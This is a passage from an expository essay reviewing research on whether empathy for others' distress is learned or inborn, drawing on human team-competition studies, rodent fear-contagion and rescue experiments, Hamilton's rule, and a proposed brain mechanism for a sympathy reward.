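| Feeling bad about a misfortune (stronger for own team) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Feeling good about good fortune (stronger for own team) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pleasure at a misfortune (stronger for other team) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Displeasure at good fortune (stronger for other team) | 0.41 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

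As the payoff account predicts, the bias was largest when the teams competed and nearly vanished when they cooperated. But even in the competitive condition, participants on average gave higher ratings for feeling bad about a rival's misfortune than for feeling good about it. Competition weakened sympathy and added some pleasure, leaving people with mixed feelings that a single scale from bad to good would not have shown.

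The gum on the bench did not help anyone win the bonus. Participants may have generalised from "a rival's failure is good for us" to "a rival's unhappiness is good for us", much as Zhang and Hackel's participants carried a value over to new scenes. Or they may have come to dislike the other team and so enjoyed its bad luck. Dislike can have this effect without any payoffs. In another experiment that Seibt and colleagues review, participants read that some computer-generated characters were malicious and deceitful. The participants' frown muscles then relaxed when those characters looked sad.

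Cikara and colleagues kept 202 of their 320 participants. Of those they excluded, 74 had answered incorrectly when asked how the teams were related. Only two of the 74 were in the competitive condition, and nearly all the others believed that the teams were competing when they were not. The results for cooperation therefore describe people who accepted that the teams were working together. The bias under cooperation would probably have been larger if the others had been included. Many people seem to assume that two teams must be rivals, which makes it hard for an experimenter to give participants a common interest just by announcing one.

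Cikara and colleagues ran a second experiment with 48 people to find out whether competition increased sympathy for teammates or reduced it for rivals. They added individuals who belonged to neither team. Participants felt about as bad for these individuals as for their own teammates (*d* = 0.04), but less bad for rivals than for teammates (*d* = 0.52). Pleasure at misfortune was higher for rivals and about equal for teammates and unaffiliated individuals. As in the dice game, opposed interests reduced concern for the opponent, but there was no sign that shared interests raised concern for a partner above the usual level.

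Team membership also affected sympathy, apart from any effect on winnings. An independent team and an unaffiliated individual had equally little effect on a participant's winnings, but only the independent team received less sympathy than the participant's own team. Cikara and colleagues suggest that people saw the unaffiliated players as individuals, whom people generally trust more than groups. The comparison is between two experiments, so differences between the samples might contribute to the result.

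Another of their experiments varied how separate the teams appeared but kept the competition the same. Seventy-two participants saw a diagram of the players' supposed social network, in which the two teams either formed separate clusters or mixed. The bias in feeling bad about misfortunes fell from 0.90 with separate clusters to 0.43 with mixed teams, and the bias in pleasure at misfortunes fell from 0.64 to 0.35. Displeasure at the other team's good fortune did not fall. A learner that tracked only its own winnings would have reacted the same way to both diagrams.

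The bias also persisted after the participant's team won. In two experiments with 45 and 49 participants, Cikara and colleagues announced halfway through the ratings that the participant's team had pulled ahead or had won. After a win, the other team could no longer take the bonus, but participants still felt less bad about its members' misfortunes (*d* = 0.40) and more pleased by them (*d* = 0.37). Cikara and colleagues suggest that people may need more time to take in a victory, or that winning may give them a sense of power that reduces empathy.

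All these results rest on what people reported, so participants might have favoured their own team because they thought the researchers expected it (a demand effect). As a check, another 57 people in a competitive game rated how good or bad each event made the person in the story feel, and they gave similar ratings for both teams. This shows that participants didn't favour their own side on every question, and that they understood a rival's misfortune as well as a teammate's. It doesn't rule out a demand effect, because someone could think it loyal to feel less sorry for a rival while still accepting that the rival was upset.

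### Another's joy and another's distress

People may learn to welcome another's happiness when it predicts their own gain without learning to dread another's distress when it predicts their own loss. Zhang and Hackel's procedure included losses as well as gains, but the effort task measured how hard people worked while viewing the character's positive emotions, and the gift cards measured how much they would give up to please it. Someone who dreads another's distress can prevent it, relieve it or avoid the sufferer, and a choice between gifts does not distinguish between these motives. A closer test would let participants pay either to end the character's misfortune or to stop watching.

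Reward structures do not always affect reactions to joy and distress equally. In the experiment that paired four faces with wins and losses, the pairing changed how strongly participants smiled at happy faces but had no significant effect on the activity of their frown muscles. In Cikara's study, participants on competing teams showed a larger bias in pleasure at misfortune than in displeasure at good fortune, while those on independent teams showed a bias only in pleasure at misfortune.

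The dice game supports the same conclusion. The women's frown muscles relaxed when they saw an opponent's happy face, even though it was bad news for them, and the only sign of competition was that they did not smile. In the android experiment, by contrast, students' frown muscles responded to losing when an opponent's smile signalled the loss. The students had lost a game by then, whereas the women had only been looking at faces their opponent might make.

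The stakes were also small. Students could win at most 9 yuan in Jie's division task, and Cikara's participants competed for a dollar. In the simple learning model, a loss ten times as large gives the cue ten times the value. Seibt and colleagues propose varying how much people can win by cooperating or competing, which would show whether reactions to another person's face grow with the stakes. Even a larger prize would not reproduce Ruth's position on the rope, where she could be hurt herself and has only a second to act on what she hears.

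## Alarm cues: distress as a warning of danger to oneself

When stones fall on two climbers, Tomas and Ruth, who are not roped together, Tomas's cry warns Ruth of a danger to them both. Animals that live in groups often face shared dangers like this, because a predator close to one is probably close to the rest. Researchers recreate this situation with rats and mice, using an electric shock to the feet as the loss. The shock should matter more to the learner than losing a dollar or 9 yuan.

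Researchers in these experiments usually measure fear by *freezing*, in which an animal crouches and moves only to breathe. As Keysers and Gazzola explain in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (2023), rodents freeze mainly when they are threatened and cannot escape, and freezing makes them harder for a predator to notice. In a typical experiment, one rat, the demonstrator, receives shocks while another, the observer, sits unharmed on the other side of a transparent wall with holes in it. The researchers time how long each rat freezes.

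### From one's own pain to another's silence

A rat that has stopped moving may be afraid, but it may also be grooming or looking at something, as the neuroscientist Marta Moita points out in *Learning what's dangerous is costly* (2020), a news release from her institute in Lisbon. Her group proposes that rats learn what stillness means through auto-conditioning, the same process by which babies may learn what crying means. When a rat is shocked, it freezes and stops making the small noises of movement, so it experiences silence together with pain and fear. When a companion freezes some days later, the rat notices the same silence and becomes afraid, although nothing has hurt it this time.

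Sudden silence can make rats freeze even without cues from sight or smell. Keysers and Gazzola report that rats freeze when a recording of another rat moving around stops. Some neurons in the auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound in the brain, respond when a sound stops. When Moita's group blocked the area where these neurons are common, rats that had learned to fear a companion's freezing no longer reacted to sudden silence.

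Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Freezing displayed by others is a learned cue of danger*, tested whether a rat must experience shock and freezing together to learn that another rat's freezing signals danger. They shocked some rats and immediately removed them from the box, before they could freeze. These rats felt the same pain as the others but did not learn to treat a companion's freezing as a threat. The researchers also used optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light, and concluded that neither pain nor immobility alone is enough for this learning.

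The order of events is a difficulty for this account, because in the learning rule a cue gains value from what follows it, whereas a rat freezes after the shock. If several shocks come in a row, however, the rat's reaction to the first comes before the second. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*, found some evidence that this matters. They gave rats three shocks, one minute apart, and studied the calls that distressed rats make at about 22 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Some rats began calling before the second or third shock, and others only after the last. The next day, the early callers froze more than the others in the company of a frightened rat, though the comparison involved only eight animals.

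The frightened companion in that experiment had learned to fear a tone, so the researchers could scare it without shocking it in front of the other rat. Rats that had previously been shocked froze when the tone frightened their companion, while rats that had never been shocked kept exploring and even stepped over the companion or tried to burrow under it. Previously shocked rats hardly froze if the companion did not fear the tone, so neither the tone nor lingering nervousness explains the reaction.

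Kim and colleagues then used an anaesthetic to block the auditory thalamus while rats received their own shocks. The rats still froze and called as usual. The next day, with their hearing back to normal, they froze much less when a companion was afraid. This is good evidence that a rat needs to hear itself during its own shocks to respond fully to a companion's fear later. It does not show what the rat needs to hear, because the anaesthetic interfered with its perception of calls, squeaks and silence.

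### Pain, or just a bad experience?

*Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (Atsak, Orre and colleagues, 2011) compared female rats that had received shocks two days earlier with rats that had not. Each rat watched a cagemate for 40 minutes. In half the pairs, the cagemate received five shocks. In the other half, the equipment made the same noises, but a plastic sheet over the floor protected the cagemate. Previously shocked rats that watched a cagemate being shocked froze for over 20 percent of the time, significantly more than the other observers.

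They might have done so because the earlier shocks had made them anxious or more attentive in general. Atsak and colleagues suggested giving another group a different but equally unpleasant experience, such as a dip in ice water. If the rats had learned what the signs of a shocked rat mean, ice water should have less effect than shocks. According to Han, Bruls and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats*, a similar later test found that earlier shocks made mice freeze when another mouse was shocked, but a forced swim did not. At the time of that paper, nobody had repeated this with rats.

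Heyes cites a 1959 experiment by Russell Church as early evidence that a rat's own shocks shape its reaction to another rat's. The rats in that experiment had received shocks paired with another rat's. This goes further than auto-conditioning, because the other rat's pain really does coincide with the learner's own, as Tomas's cries do on the rope. In the experiments by Cruz, Kim and Atsak, the observers were alone when they were shocked, so another rat's distress had never predicted a shock for them. They carried over what they had learned from their own distress.

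Experiments have given conflicting results about which sounds carry the warning. Kim and colleagues thought ultrasonic calls were crucial, but when Atsak and colleagues played recordings of such calls, rats froze only about 5 percent of the time, no more than when they heard a lower-pitched version of the same sounds. A recording that also included the audible noises caused more freezing, especially in rats that had been shocked. Keysers and Gazzola cite playback experiments, including one by Packheiser and colleagues (2022), in which recorded pain squeaks made listeners freeze.

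The case for auto-conditioning looks weakest for ultrasonic calls. *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation*, a review, argues that rats learn to associate these calls with danger by hearing other rats, not themselves. Surgery that silenced many rats before they were shocked did not weaken their later reaction to recorded calls. Rats may therefore learn what the calls mean mainly from other rats, even though they may learn what silence means from their own silence.

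### Strangers, cagemates and unshocked rats

If another's fear serves mainly as a warning, it should not matter much whose fear it is. Han and colleagues tested this with male rats. The day before the test, each observer received four shocks alone. This took place in a box with different lighting, wallpaper and smells from the test box, so that the observer would not learn to fear the test box itself. On the test day, the observer spent 12 minutes with a second rat, the demonstrator, without shocks, and then 12 minutes in which the demonstrator received five shocks. Some pairs had never met before the test, and others had lived together for one, three or five weeks.

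The researchers fitted several equations to the results from 32 pairs and compared how well each predicted pairs left out of the fitting. The best one for the shock period was very simple:

observer's freezing = 0.85 × demonstrator's freezing

If the demonstrator froze 60 percent of the time, the observer would be expected to freeze about 51 percent of the time, although it received no shocks. Letting this ratio vary with familiarity did not improve the predictions. The separate estimates were 0.87 for strangers and 0.77, 0.93 and 0.77 for pairs that had lived together for one, three and five weeks.

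A second experiment, with 60 pairs, included demonstrators of a strain that the observer had never encountered. The best estimate was again 0.85. The rats could tell the strains apart, because in a separate test they spent more time near their own. Strain had a detectable effect only in a second-by-second analysis, where observers' freezing followed the timing of an unfamiliar strain's freezing slightly less closely. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the shocks may have been strong enough to make nearly every observer freeze, which would hide a preference for friends. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition of a Shared Experience*, too, previously shocked mice froze at similar levels whether they saw cagemates or strangers receive shocks.

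The observer's own history made much more difference. Nine observers in Han's study had spent time in the first box without receiving shocks. In an analysis comparing them with shocked observers, the link between the observer's freezing and the demonstrator's was 0.38 for the unshocked rats and 0.69 for the shocked ones. (The second figure is below 0.85 because this equation included a small amount of extra freezing for the shocked rats regardless of what the demonstrator did.) The unshocked rats still froze from the demonstrator's third shock onwards, so prior pain strengthened the reaction but wasn't strictly necessary for it.

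Fear also passed back from the observer to the rat receiving the shocks. In the first experiment, the best equation for the shock period was:

demonstrator's freezing = 0.47 + 0.37 × observer's freezing

The demonstrator would freeze 47 percent of the time with a completely calm observer, and about 66 percent of the time with an observer that froze half the time. To test whether the observer's freezing caused the demonstrator to freeze more, Han and colleagues injected some observers with a drug that silences part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region also active in people who see someone in pain. These observers froze for 30 percent of the shock period, compared with 84 percent for observers injected with salt water. The demonstrators paired with the drugged observers also froze less, although these demonstrators received the usual shocks and no drug.

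This last result is hard to explain as sympathy, because a rat in pain has no reason to feel sorry for an unharmed neighbour. It does have a reason to notice that the neighbour seems unworried, since a companion's calm can signal safety just as its fear can warn of danger.

### Why two frightened rats do better than one

Han and colleagues used a computer simulation to show how such a link could pay. At each moment there either is a danger or there isn't. A simulated animal receives a signal that is higher on average when there is, but random noise makes the signal unreliable. On its own, the animal freezes whenever the signal passes a threshold. A socially informed animal adjusts the signal first:

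adjusted signal = danger + noise + b × (other's freezing a moment ago − 0.5)

The companion's behavior counts as 1 if it froze and 0 if it did not, and b sets its weight. When b is 1, a companion that froze adds 0.5 to the signal and one that moved subtracts 0.5.

Suppose danger adds 1 to the signal, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. An animal on its own then freezes in 69 percent of dangerous moments and 31 percent of safe ones. If two such animals each take the other's freezing into account with b at 1, these figures settle at about 76 and 24 percent. Each animal misses fewer dangers and has fewer false alarms, because the other is in effect a second detector with independent noise.

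Han and colleagues found that the link helped, or at least did no harm, at nearly all the values they tried. An animal gained most when its signal was two or three times as noisy as its companion's, and the better-informed companion lost nothing by listening to it. The link did harm when it was strong and there was very little noise, because an animal that could see the danger had gone sometimes kept freezing in response to its companion having been frozen a moment earlier. The researchers used their equations for real demonstrators to estimate b at roughly 0.8 and 1.3 in the two experiments, within the range where the link helps.

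The simulation contains no births, deaths or inheritance, so it does not show the trait evolving. It does show that natural selection could favour the trait through its benefit to each animal, without any appeal to the good of the group. The simulation also assumes that the two animals make independent mistakes. This matters because another's fear, like any distress cue, is useful only if it adds to what an animal can sense for itself. If the same harmless crash frightens both animals, each will take the other's fear as confirmation, even though it adds no information.

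### Inborn and learned alarm

Some alarm responses are probably inborn, because an animal that had to learn every warning sign from experience might die the first time it met a danger. Han and colleagues suggest that rodents may respond without training to pheromones, the chemical signals that other rodents give off when frightened, but may need training to respond to squeaks and silence. Mice that have never been shocked do freeze when they see another mouse being shocked, though they have usually watched 20 shocks, compared with five in Han's study.

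Many responses are partly innate and partly learned. According to the review of ultrasonic calls, rats are born able to recognise the 22-kilohertz call but need some experience to connect it with danger. They make that connection unusually well. When experimenters paired the call with shocks, rats remembered the association longer than one with any other call, and it was more resistant to extinction. In terms of the learning rule, rats seem to have evolved a high learning rate for this cue and a low rate for unlearning it.

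Learning lets an animal use signs that evolution could not have prepared it for, including those of other species. Keysers and Gazzola cite a review by Robert Magrath and colleagues of eavesdropping, in which animals hide or flee when they hear another species' alarm calls. A small bird could learn to respond to an unfamiliar call if hawks tended to appear shortly after it. The bird need not feel anything for the caller, which might compete with it for food, and flying over to help would not benefit the bird. Han and colleagues point out that scientists have generally regarded eavesdropping as selfish and the spread of fear within a species as sociable, but suspect the two may not be so different.

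An entirely inborn response to another's fear, like the built-in penalty for another's distress, might persist even if that fear never again came before danger. But if the response evolved for self-protection, it would still be a response to danger, and would make the animal hide instead of helping the sufferer.

### Heyes on shared experience

Heyes goes further, arguing that people and other animals learn emotional contagion, the automatic catching of another's feeling, by connecting how an emotion looks or sounds with how it feels. Auto-conditioning can supply this connection for a cry or a squeak but not for a wince, because people don't see their own faces when they are hurt.

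People can learn to connect a feeling with the sight of its expression through shared events, as when football supporters see each other grimace at a missed goal, or through being imitated by their parents. Heyes cites studies in which Western babies spent about 65 percent of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. During these exchanges the two made matching expressions or movements about once a minute, and in 79 percent of cases the caregiver had copied the baby. A baby who feels miserable and sees a miserable face could learn to connect the two. Engineers have built a robot that learns in this way. After a person had imitated its expressions, it responded to human smiles and frowns with matching ones.

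Heyes's theory also accounts for contagion between species. Dogs and their owners hear the same bangs and greet the same visitors, so each has many chances to learn which events go with the other's excitement or alarm. The theory explains why an animal might respond more strongly to companions it knows, since it has shared more events with them. Han's rats showed little sign of this preference, but that need not count against the theory. If they had learned mainly from their own squeaks and silences, they would have responded as strongly to strangers that sounded similar.

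Her claim that rodents catch fear only if they have been shocked themselves is too strong, because Han's unshocked rats and inexperienced mice also froze, though less. A broader claim, that they need some earlier experience of distress, could still hold. Atsak and colleagues point out that laboratory rats have usually been grabbed, handled and transported, and may have squeaked and struggled at the time, so a rat that has never been shocked has probably still experienced distress.

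If contagion is learned, new experience should be able to reverse it. In Englis and colleagues' experiment, 16 trials of opposite pairings were enough to produce indifference or counter-empathy. Heyes found no evidence that people learn matching responses more easily than opposite ones. She argues that companions come to share fear because they face the same dangers.

### What the warning is good for

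Shared danger can keep another's distress unpleasant for as long as the danger lasts, but it mostly rewards self-protective actions. Keysers and Gazzola report that observers given somewhere to hide or a way out tend to use it instead of freezing. The response also depends on how close the danger seems. If a rat receives shocks elsewhere and then joins a companion in a new place, both rear up and look around, as they would for a distant threat. Fear spreads even among fruit flies and zebrafish, which do not look after their young.

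Animals sometimes approach another animal whose fear frightens them. Atsak's previously shocked observers spent more time than the others in the half of the box nearer the suffering cagemate, both during and after the shocks. They may have wanted to comfort it, but Keysers and Gazzola point out that approaching a distressed rat gives access to chemical signals that carry only a short distance, so the observers may have been gathering information.

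The main rival theory is that contagion evolved from parental care, because a parent distressed by its young's distress would look after them. This fits the findings that oxytocin, a hormone associated with motherhood, increases emotional contagion and that mice catch more fear from siblings. The two theories are compatible, since a response that evolved for one purpose may later serve another. Brain recordings show that some neurons in a rat's anterior cingulate cortex respond both to its own pain and to another rat's, but this does not settle the question either, because the observer might be reliving its own pain only to prepare for more.

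One way to separate concern from self-protection is to signal to the observer that it is safe. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, lights signalled which of two rats was about to receive a shock. Rats did not freeze more while their companion was being shocked than they did on neutral trials. This is what one would expect if the companion's pain mattered only as a warning. The result was not entirely clear-cut, because rats in company froze a similar amount whether the companion or they themselves were due to be shocked. The lack of freezing also does not prove that the rats felt no concern, since people who feel sorry for someone do not usually freeze.

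As with people, a choice between ending the other's suffering and escaping from it would be better evidence of an animal's motive. *Why help others?* describes rats that learned to press a bar to help a screaming rat suspended in the air, but rats also pressed a bar to switch off a recording of screams. An animal moved by concern should keep helping even when it could stop the noise with less effort, when it can easily leave, and when long experience has taught it that the other's distress never leads to harm for itself. In another experiment from the same review, rats that could retreat to a dark room took longer to free a trapped cagemate than rats that could not. The delay suggests that relief from their own distress was part of the motive. Those that opened the door anyway may have cared about the cagemate, or may just have wanted its company.

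## Kin and regular partners: when another's loss is costly over a lifetime or a lineage

The rope jerks about a second after Tomas cries out, so Ruth can easily learn to connect the two. If Tomas were her brother, or the only person in the valley willing to climb with her, his injury could also cause her losses that take years to appear, such as a nephew who is never born or a rescue Tomas never makes. She would be unlikely to learn about those losses from experience.

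A relative's losses can shape an animal's behavior even when the animal gains nothing in its own lifetime from preventing them, because both learning and natural selection adjust behavior. Learning works within one life and responds only to rewards the learner receives. Natural selection works over generations by making some genes more common than others, and genes help build the reward system from which an animal learns. Selection can therefore make another's welfare part of the primary reward. A relative's distress would then be bad in itself, as a burn is.

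### Hamilton's rule

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964), the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread even though it harms the helper. His condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is:

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. The r is relatedness, not reward as in the learning rule, and is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

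Suppose that a rare gene makes a bird carry food to its sister's nest whenever her chicks cry, and that the bird then raises one chick fewer (c = 1) while the sister raises three more (b = 3). A chick inherits any given gene from a parent half the time, so the helper's missing chick removes half a copy of the gene from the next generation, on average. The sister has the gene with probability 1/2 (r = 1/2) and passes it to half of her chicks, so her three extra chicks add 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.75 copies. The gene makes a net gain of 0.25 copies each time and spreads. In general it gains b × r × 1/2 copies and loses c × 1/2, so it spreads whenever rb exceeds c. If the bird helped a half-sister instead (r = 1/4), with the same b and c, the gene would gain only 0.375 copies, lose 0.5, and die out.

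The helper flies further, eats less and raises fewer chicks, and gets nothing in return. A bird that learned only from its own rewards would stop answering the cries, because doing so left it tired and hungry. The helping can last only if the bird inherits some response that sustains it.

That response could be a reflex, such as dropping food into any open beak, but a reflex works only in situations like the ones it evolved in. If the cries were unpleasant in themselves, the bird could use everything it had learned about finding food and avoiding hawks to make them stop. Byrnes (2024) argues similarly in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that nearly all complex social animals have fixed ways of helping and hurting one another, so presumably they also benefit from pursuing the same ends through learning, which is more flexible.

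Hamilton's rule suggests how large a built-in penalty for a relative's loss should be. If a bird's rewards tracked offspring exactly, the loss of three of a sister's chicks would feel as bad as the loss of 1.5 of its own, so the bird should give up one of its own chicks to save them. For a half-sister's chicks the figure would be 0.75, and the bird should not help. Real pleasures and pains track offspring only loosely, and birds cannot inspect each other's genes, so they rely on cues to kinship, such as having shared a nest, which can be wrong. Small birds wear themselves out feeding a cuckoo chick because they respond to a cue that nearly always identified their ancestors' own young.

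### A stake in a partner's survival

Unrelated animals can also depend on one another. In *Cooperation through interdependence* (2005), Gilbert Roberts replaced relatedness with a stake, s, which measures how much the helper's own prospects of surviving and reproducing improve when the recipient's do. Helping pays when:

sb > c

In a group of four animals that take turns watching for predators while the others feed, a helper might lose 1 unit by saving another animal, which gains 10. If the helper's stake in that animal is 0.2, the helper gets back 2 units in the form of safer meals, more than it lost. In a herd of a thousand, one more lookout would make hardly any difference, so the same rescue would leave the helper worse off.

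*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (2018), by Athena Aktipis and colleagues, treats kinship and stakes of this kind as forms of fitness interdependence, the degree to which organisms affect each other's success in passing on their genes. It can be positive, as between mates raising young together, or negative, as between rivals for a territory. The idea resembles Kelley and Thibaut's correspondence of outcomes, but it is measured in descendants instead of satisfaction. Two friends who enjoy weekends in the mountains together may have closely corresponding outcomes without affecting how many descendants either will have.

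Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2012) argue in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* that human ancestors came to have an unusually large stake in their partners' welfare. Chimpanzees sometimes hunt monkeys in groups, but they can live on fruit that each finds for itself. On this account, early humans lost that alternative and had to forage together or go hungry. An injured partner meant a poor hunt the next day, so individuals benefited from looking after their partners. They also benefited from being good partners, because others could exclude anyone who took all the meat.

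Experiments with children offer some support. Three-year-olds share rewards more equally after working together to get them than after finding them by chance, and chimpanzees show little sign of this difference. But sharing toys is not the same as minding a partner's pain, and nobody can observe how people foraged hundreds of thousands of years ago.

Unlike relatedness, a stake in a partner's welfare brings the benefit of helping back to the helper, so a learner could in principle discover it. In practice, the learner has few chances to do so, and the consequences come late. The hungry weeks begin long after the accident, and a hunter who loses the only available partner may not live to apply what they have learned. Ruth needed about ten falls to learn the full value of a cry, but she can't lose Tomas ten times. An inborn penalty for a partner's suffering would give her a reason to help him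 without first having to learn from such losses.

### Losing someone who would have helped

Partners who take turns to help each other also have something to lose. Robert Trivers proposed in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) that help between unrelated individuals can evolve if they repay it over time. Suppose that on every trip Ruth and Tomas each help the other once. Giving help costs 2 units and receiving it is worth 10, so each of them gains 8 units a trip. After any trip there is a 90 percent chance of another. What Tomas is worth to Ruth is then:

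value of a partner = (b − c) × w ÷ (1 − w)

Here w is the chance of another trip, b is the benefit of receiving help and c is what the helper loses by giving it. The last part, 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, is the average number of trips still to come. Tomas is worth 72 units to Ruth, and she loses all of them if frostbite ends his climbing, even if she is unhurt.

She loses much less if she can replace him. If she missed two trips and then found someone equally good, she would lose about 14 units from his frostbite. A selfish partner should therefore care most about people who are hard to replace and whom they expect to know for a long time.

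Such a partner should also care less about hopeless cases. A rescue that raises Tomas's chance of recovery from 20 to 70 percent is worth 36 units to Ruth. If he is so badly hurt that it would raise his chance only from 0 to 5 percent, it is worth 3.6, and she would do better to save her strength. If she instead had a built-in penalty that grew with his suffering, his distress would be hardest for her to bear when he was least likely to help her in return.

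Tomas might also stop helping Ruth because he is angry with her. His anger would then predict the same loss as his frostbite, and she would learn to dread both, although she might prevent the frostbite by giving him warm boots and resolve the anger by apologizing.

*Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* cites studies in which individuals who had received help became more willing to help others as well as the original helper. An individual investing carefully in one partnership would not help the others, since they have given no sign that they will repay it. Either a simpler inherited tendency to help after being helped or a learned expectation that being with others brings rewards would produce this pattern.

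### A lever that hurts a neighbour

Laboratory rats rarely have one hunting partner for life, but experiments can test what they will give up to spare another rat. *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) let rats press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, one of which took about twice as much force as the other. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, that lever also gave a one-second shock to its cagemate, which sat behind a perforated transparent wall. On each of the three test days, the rat had to press each lever twice and then made 20 free choices.

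When pressing their preferred lever shocked a cagemate, 9 of 24 rats used it 25 to 80 percent less than before, a statistically significant drop for each. When neither lever gave a shock, only 1 of 14 rats changed this much. In another group of 8, the cagemates received the same pattern of shocks as in the pairs with the strongest switching, but at moments unrelated to the lever, and no rat switched. A cagemate's distress was therefore not enough to change the rats' choices unless it resulted from what they did. A few rats in the main group sometimes refused both levers, and one of them went without a pellet on 32 of its 60 free choices.

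The researchers also varied how many pellets the harmful lever gave. When it gave two and the harmless lever gave one, 3 of 7 rats switched. When the harmful lever gave three, none of 11 did. If pellets and shocks add up as simply as the learning rule assumes, a cagemate's shock was worse than losing one pellet for those three rats, but not clearly worse than losing two for any of the 11.

All 24 rats in the main group had first received four shocks themselves, alone in the neighbour's compartment. Of 14 rats without this experience, 2 switched, and the group's preference did not change significantly. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues consider the evidence for this difference tentative. If the difference is real, it fits Atsak's finding that rats that have been shocked themselves freeze more when a cagemate is shocked.

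Rats did not need a long partnership to switch. Those with unfamiliar neighbours also used the harmful lever less on average, although only 2 of 12 switched significantly as individuals. The rats that kept pressing the harmful lever were able to change, because they moved to the other lever as readily as the rest when it offered three pellets. Habit made a difference, however, as a further 21 rats showed no significant switching as a group after about 480 extra practice trials.

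Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues point out that the neighbour's reactions might remind a rat of its own shocks or make it fear for its own safety, and that rats will also change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. They do not call the rats altruistic. The experiment shows that another's distress can work as a punishment, but not why it does.

The switchers avoided the harmful lever for three days, although pressing it never gave them a shock during that time. Their avoidance doesn't establish a built-in penalty, because they had little chance to learn that the lever was safe for them. A mere prediction of danger should begin to fade with safe presses, but the most determined switchers made only the six forced presses, which is too few to show whether the negative value would have lasted.

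Rodents may also respond differently to another's pain than to its fear. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, which pooled earlier experiments, found that observers that had caught another's pain often went on to help the animal in pain, with an average effect of 1.00. The effect for fear was 0.11 on the same scale and could have been zero. This difference would make sense if another's fear mainly warns of nearby danger, while an injury is a loss that care can reduce. However, the analysis included only five results of each kind.

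### Trapped rats and familiar strains

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) tested whether rats would act to end another rat's trouble, rather than just avoid a lever that harms it, and whether relatedness affected which rats they helped. They shut one rat in a narrow transparent tube in the middle of an arena and left another free to walk around it. Only the free rat could open the door. The pair met for an hour a day for 12 days, and a rat counted as an opener if it opened the door at least three times, including two days in a row.

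The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawleys. The trapped rats were either of the same strain or black-and-white Long-Evans rats:

| Free rat's earlier company | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain | Strangers of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Strangers of other strain | 4 of 16 |
| One rat of other strain | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
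| One rat of other strain, for about two weeks | Strangers of other strain | 8 of 12 |
| Other strain from birth | Strangers of other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Other strain from birth | Strangers of own strain | 1 of 8 |

Genetic similarity alone made no difference. Rats raised by Long-Evans mothers freed Long-Evans strangers but mostly left rats of their own strain trapped in the tube. Two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat was enough to make most rats free others that looked and smelled like it.

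This does not contradict Hamilton's rule, which concerns the average effects of a gene, not what an animal knows. As Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues note, social animals in nature usually live with relatives, so a rat that helps the kind of rat it grew up with will mostly help its kin. The researchers separated a cue from the kinship it normally indicates, much as a cuckoo does by laying its eggs in another bird's nest, and the rats followed the cue. The evidence from fostered rats is weaker than the rest because those rats were more anxious than the others and the experiment had no comparison group of rats fostered within their own strain.

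The free rats may have opened the door because they like company, rather than to help. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) changed the order of the tests. When the trapped rat could come out only into a separate compartment, rats new to the task did not learn to free it. They learned once freeing it brought the two together, and they kept freeing it after the researchers separated them again. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube voluntarily, which makes it doubtful that they were still in much distress.

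In a later experiment, rats could choose each day between a companion trapped in a tube (and released when they came to it), a free companion, and an empty chamber. Over the first 12 days, 19 rats visited the free companion 48 percent of the time and the trapped one 30 percent, as one would expect if they were looking for company.

Company explains only part of this helping, though. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 studies and found five in which rodents learned to open the door even though researchers blocked contact afterwards. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, a clear divider with holes kept the rats apart after the release. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain.

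The last figure suggests a different reading of the strain experiments. If rats free strangers about as often as cagemates when they won't have to meet them, familiarity may affect whom a rat wants to meet more than whose distress bothers it. Groups of 8 are too small to settle this. The divider also let the rats see and smell each other, so they still had some company.

A rat may open the door for company or to relieve its own discomfort. The second motive is harder to rule out because it would produce exactly the same behavior as concern for the other rat. An inborn penalty for another's distress would work through this kind of discomfort anyway.

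### How a brain could penalise a friend's suffering

Relatedness and stakes can explain why a penalty for another's suffering might evolve, but not how genes could build one. Each person's brain forms its own concepts of Tomas and of misery from experience, so the thought that Tomas is miserable poses the same problem as the spider behind the sofa. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and the "Sympathy Reward" in his later post is based on that solution.

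When Ruth sees Tomas's face or hears his voice, inborn detectors in her brainstem switch on a signal that she is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from the state of her own body. Any feeling still active in her cortex, the outer part of the brain that models the world, will then tend to be one she associates with Tomas. Another group of neurons, which has learned from her own good and bad moments to recognise displeasure, responds. Because the first signal is on, her brainstem treats the displeasure as his and produces a penalty.

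Two further settings determine the sign and size of the result. One runs from friend to enemy, and the other is a brief jump in bodily arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person. In simplified form:

social reward = friend or enemy (+ or −) × importance × how the other seems to feel

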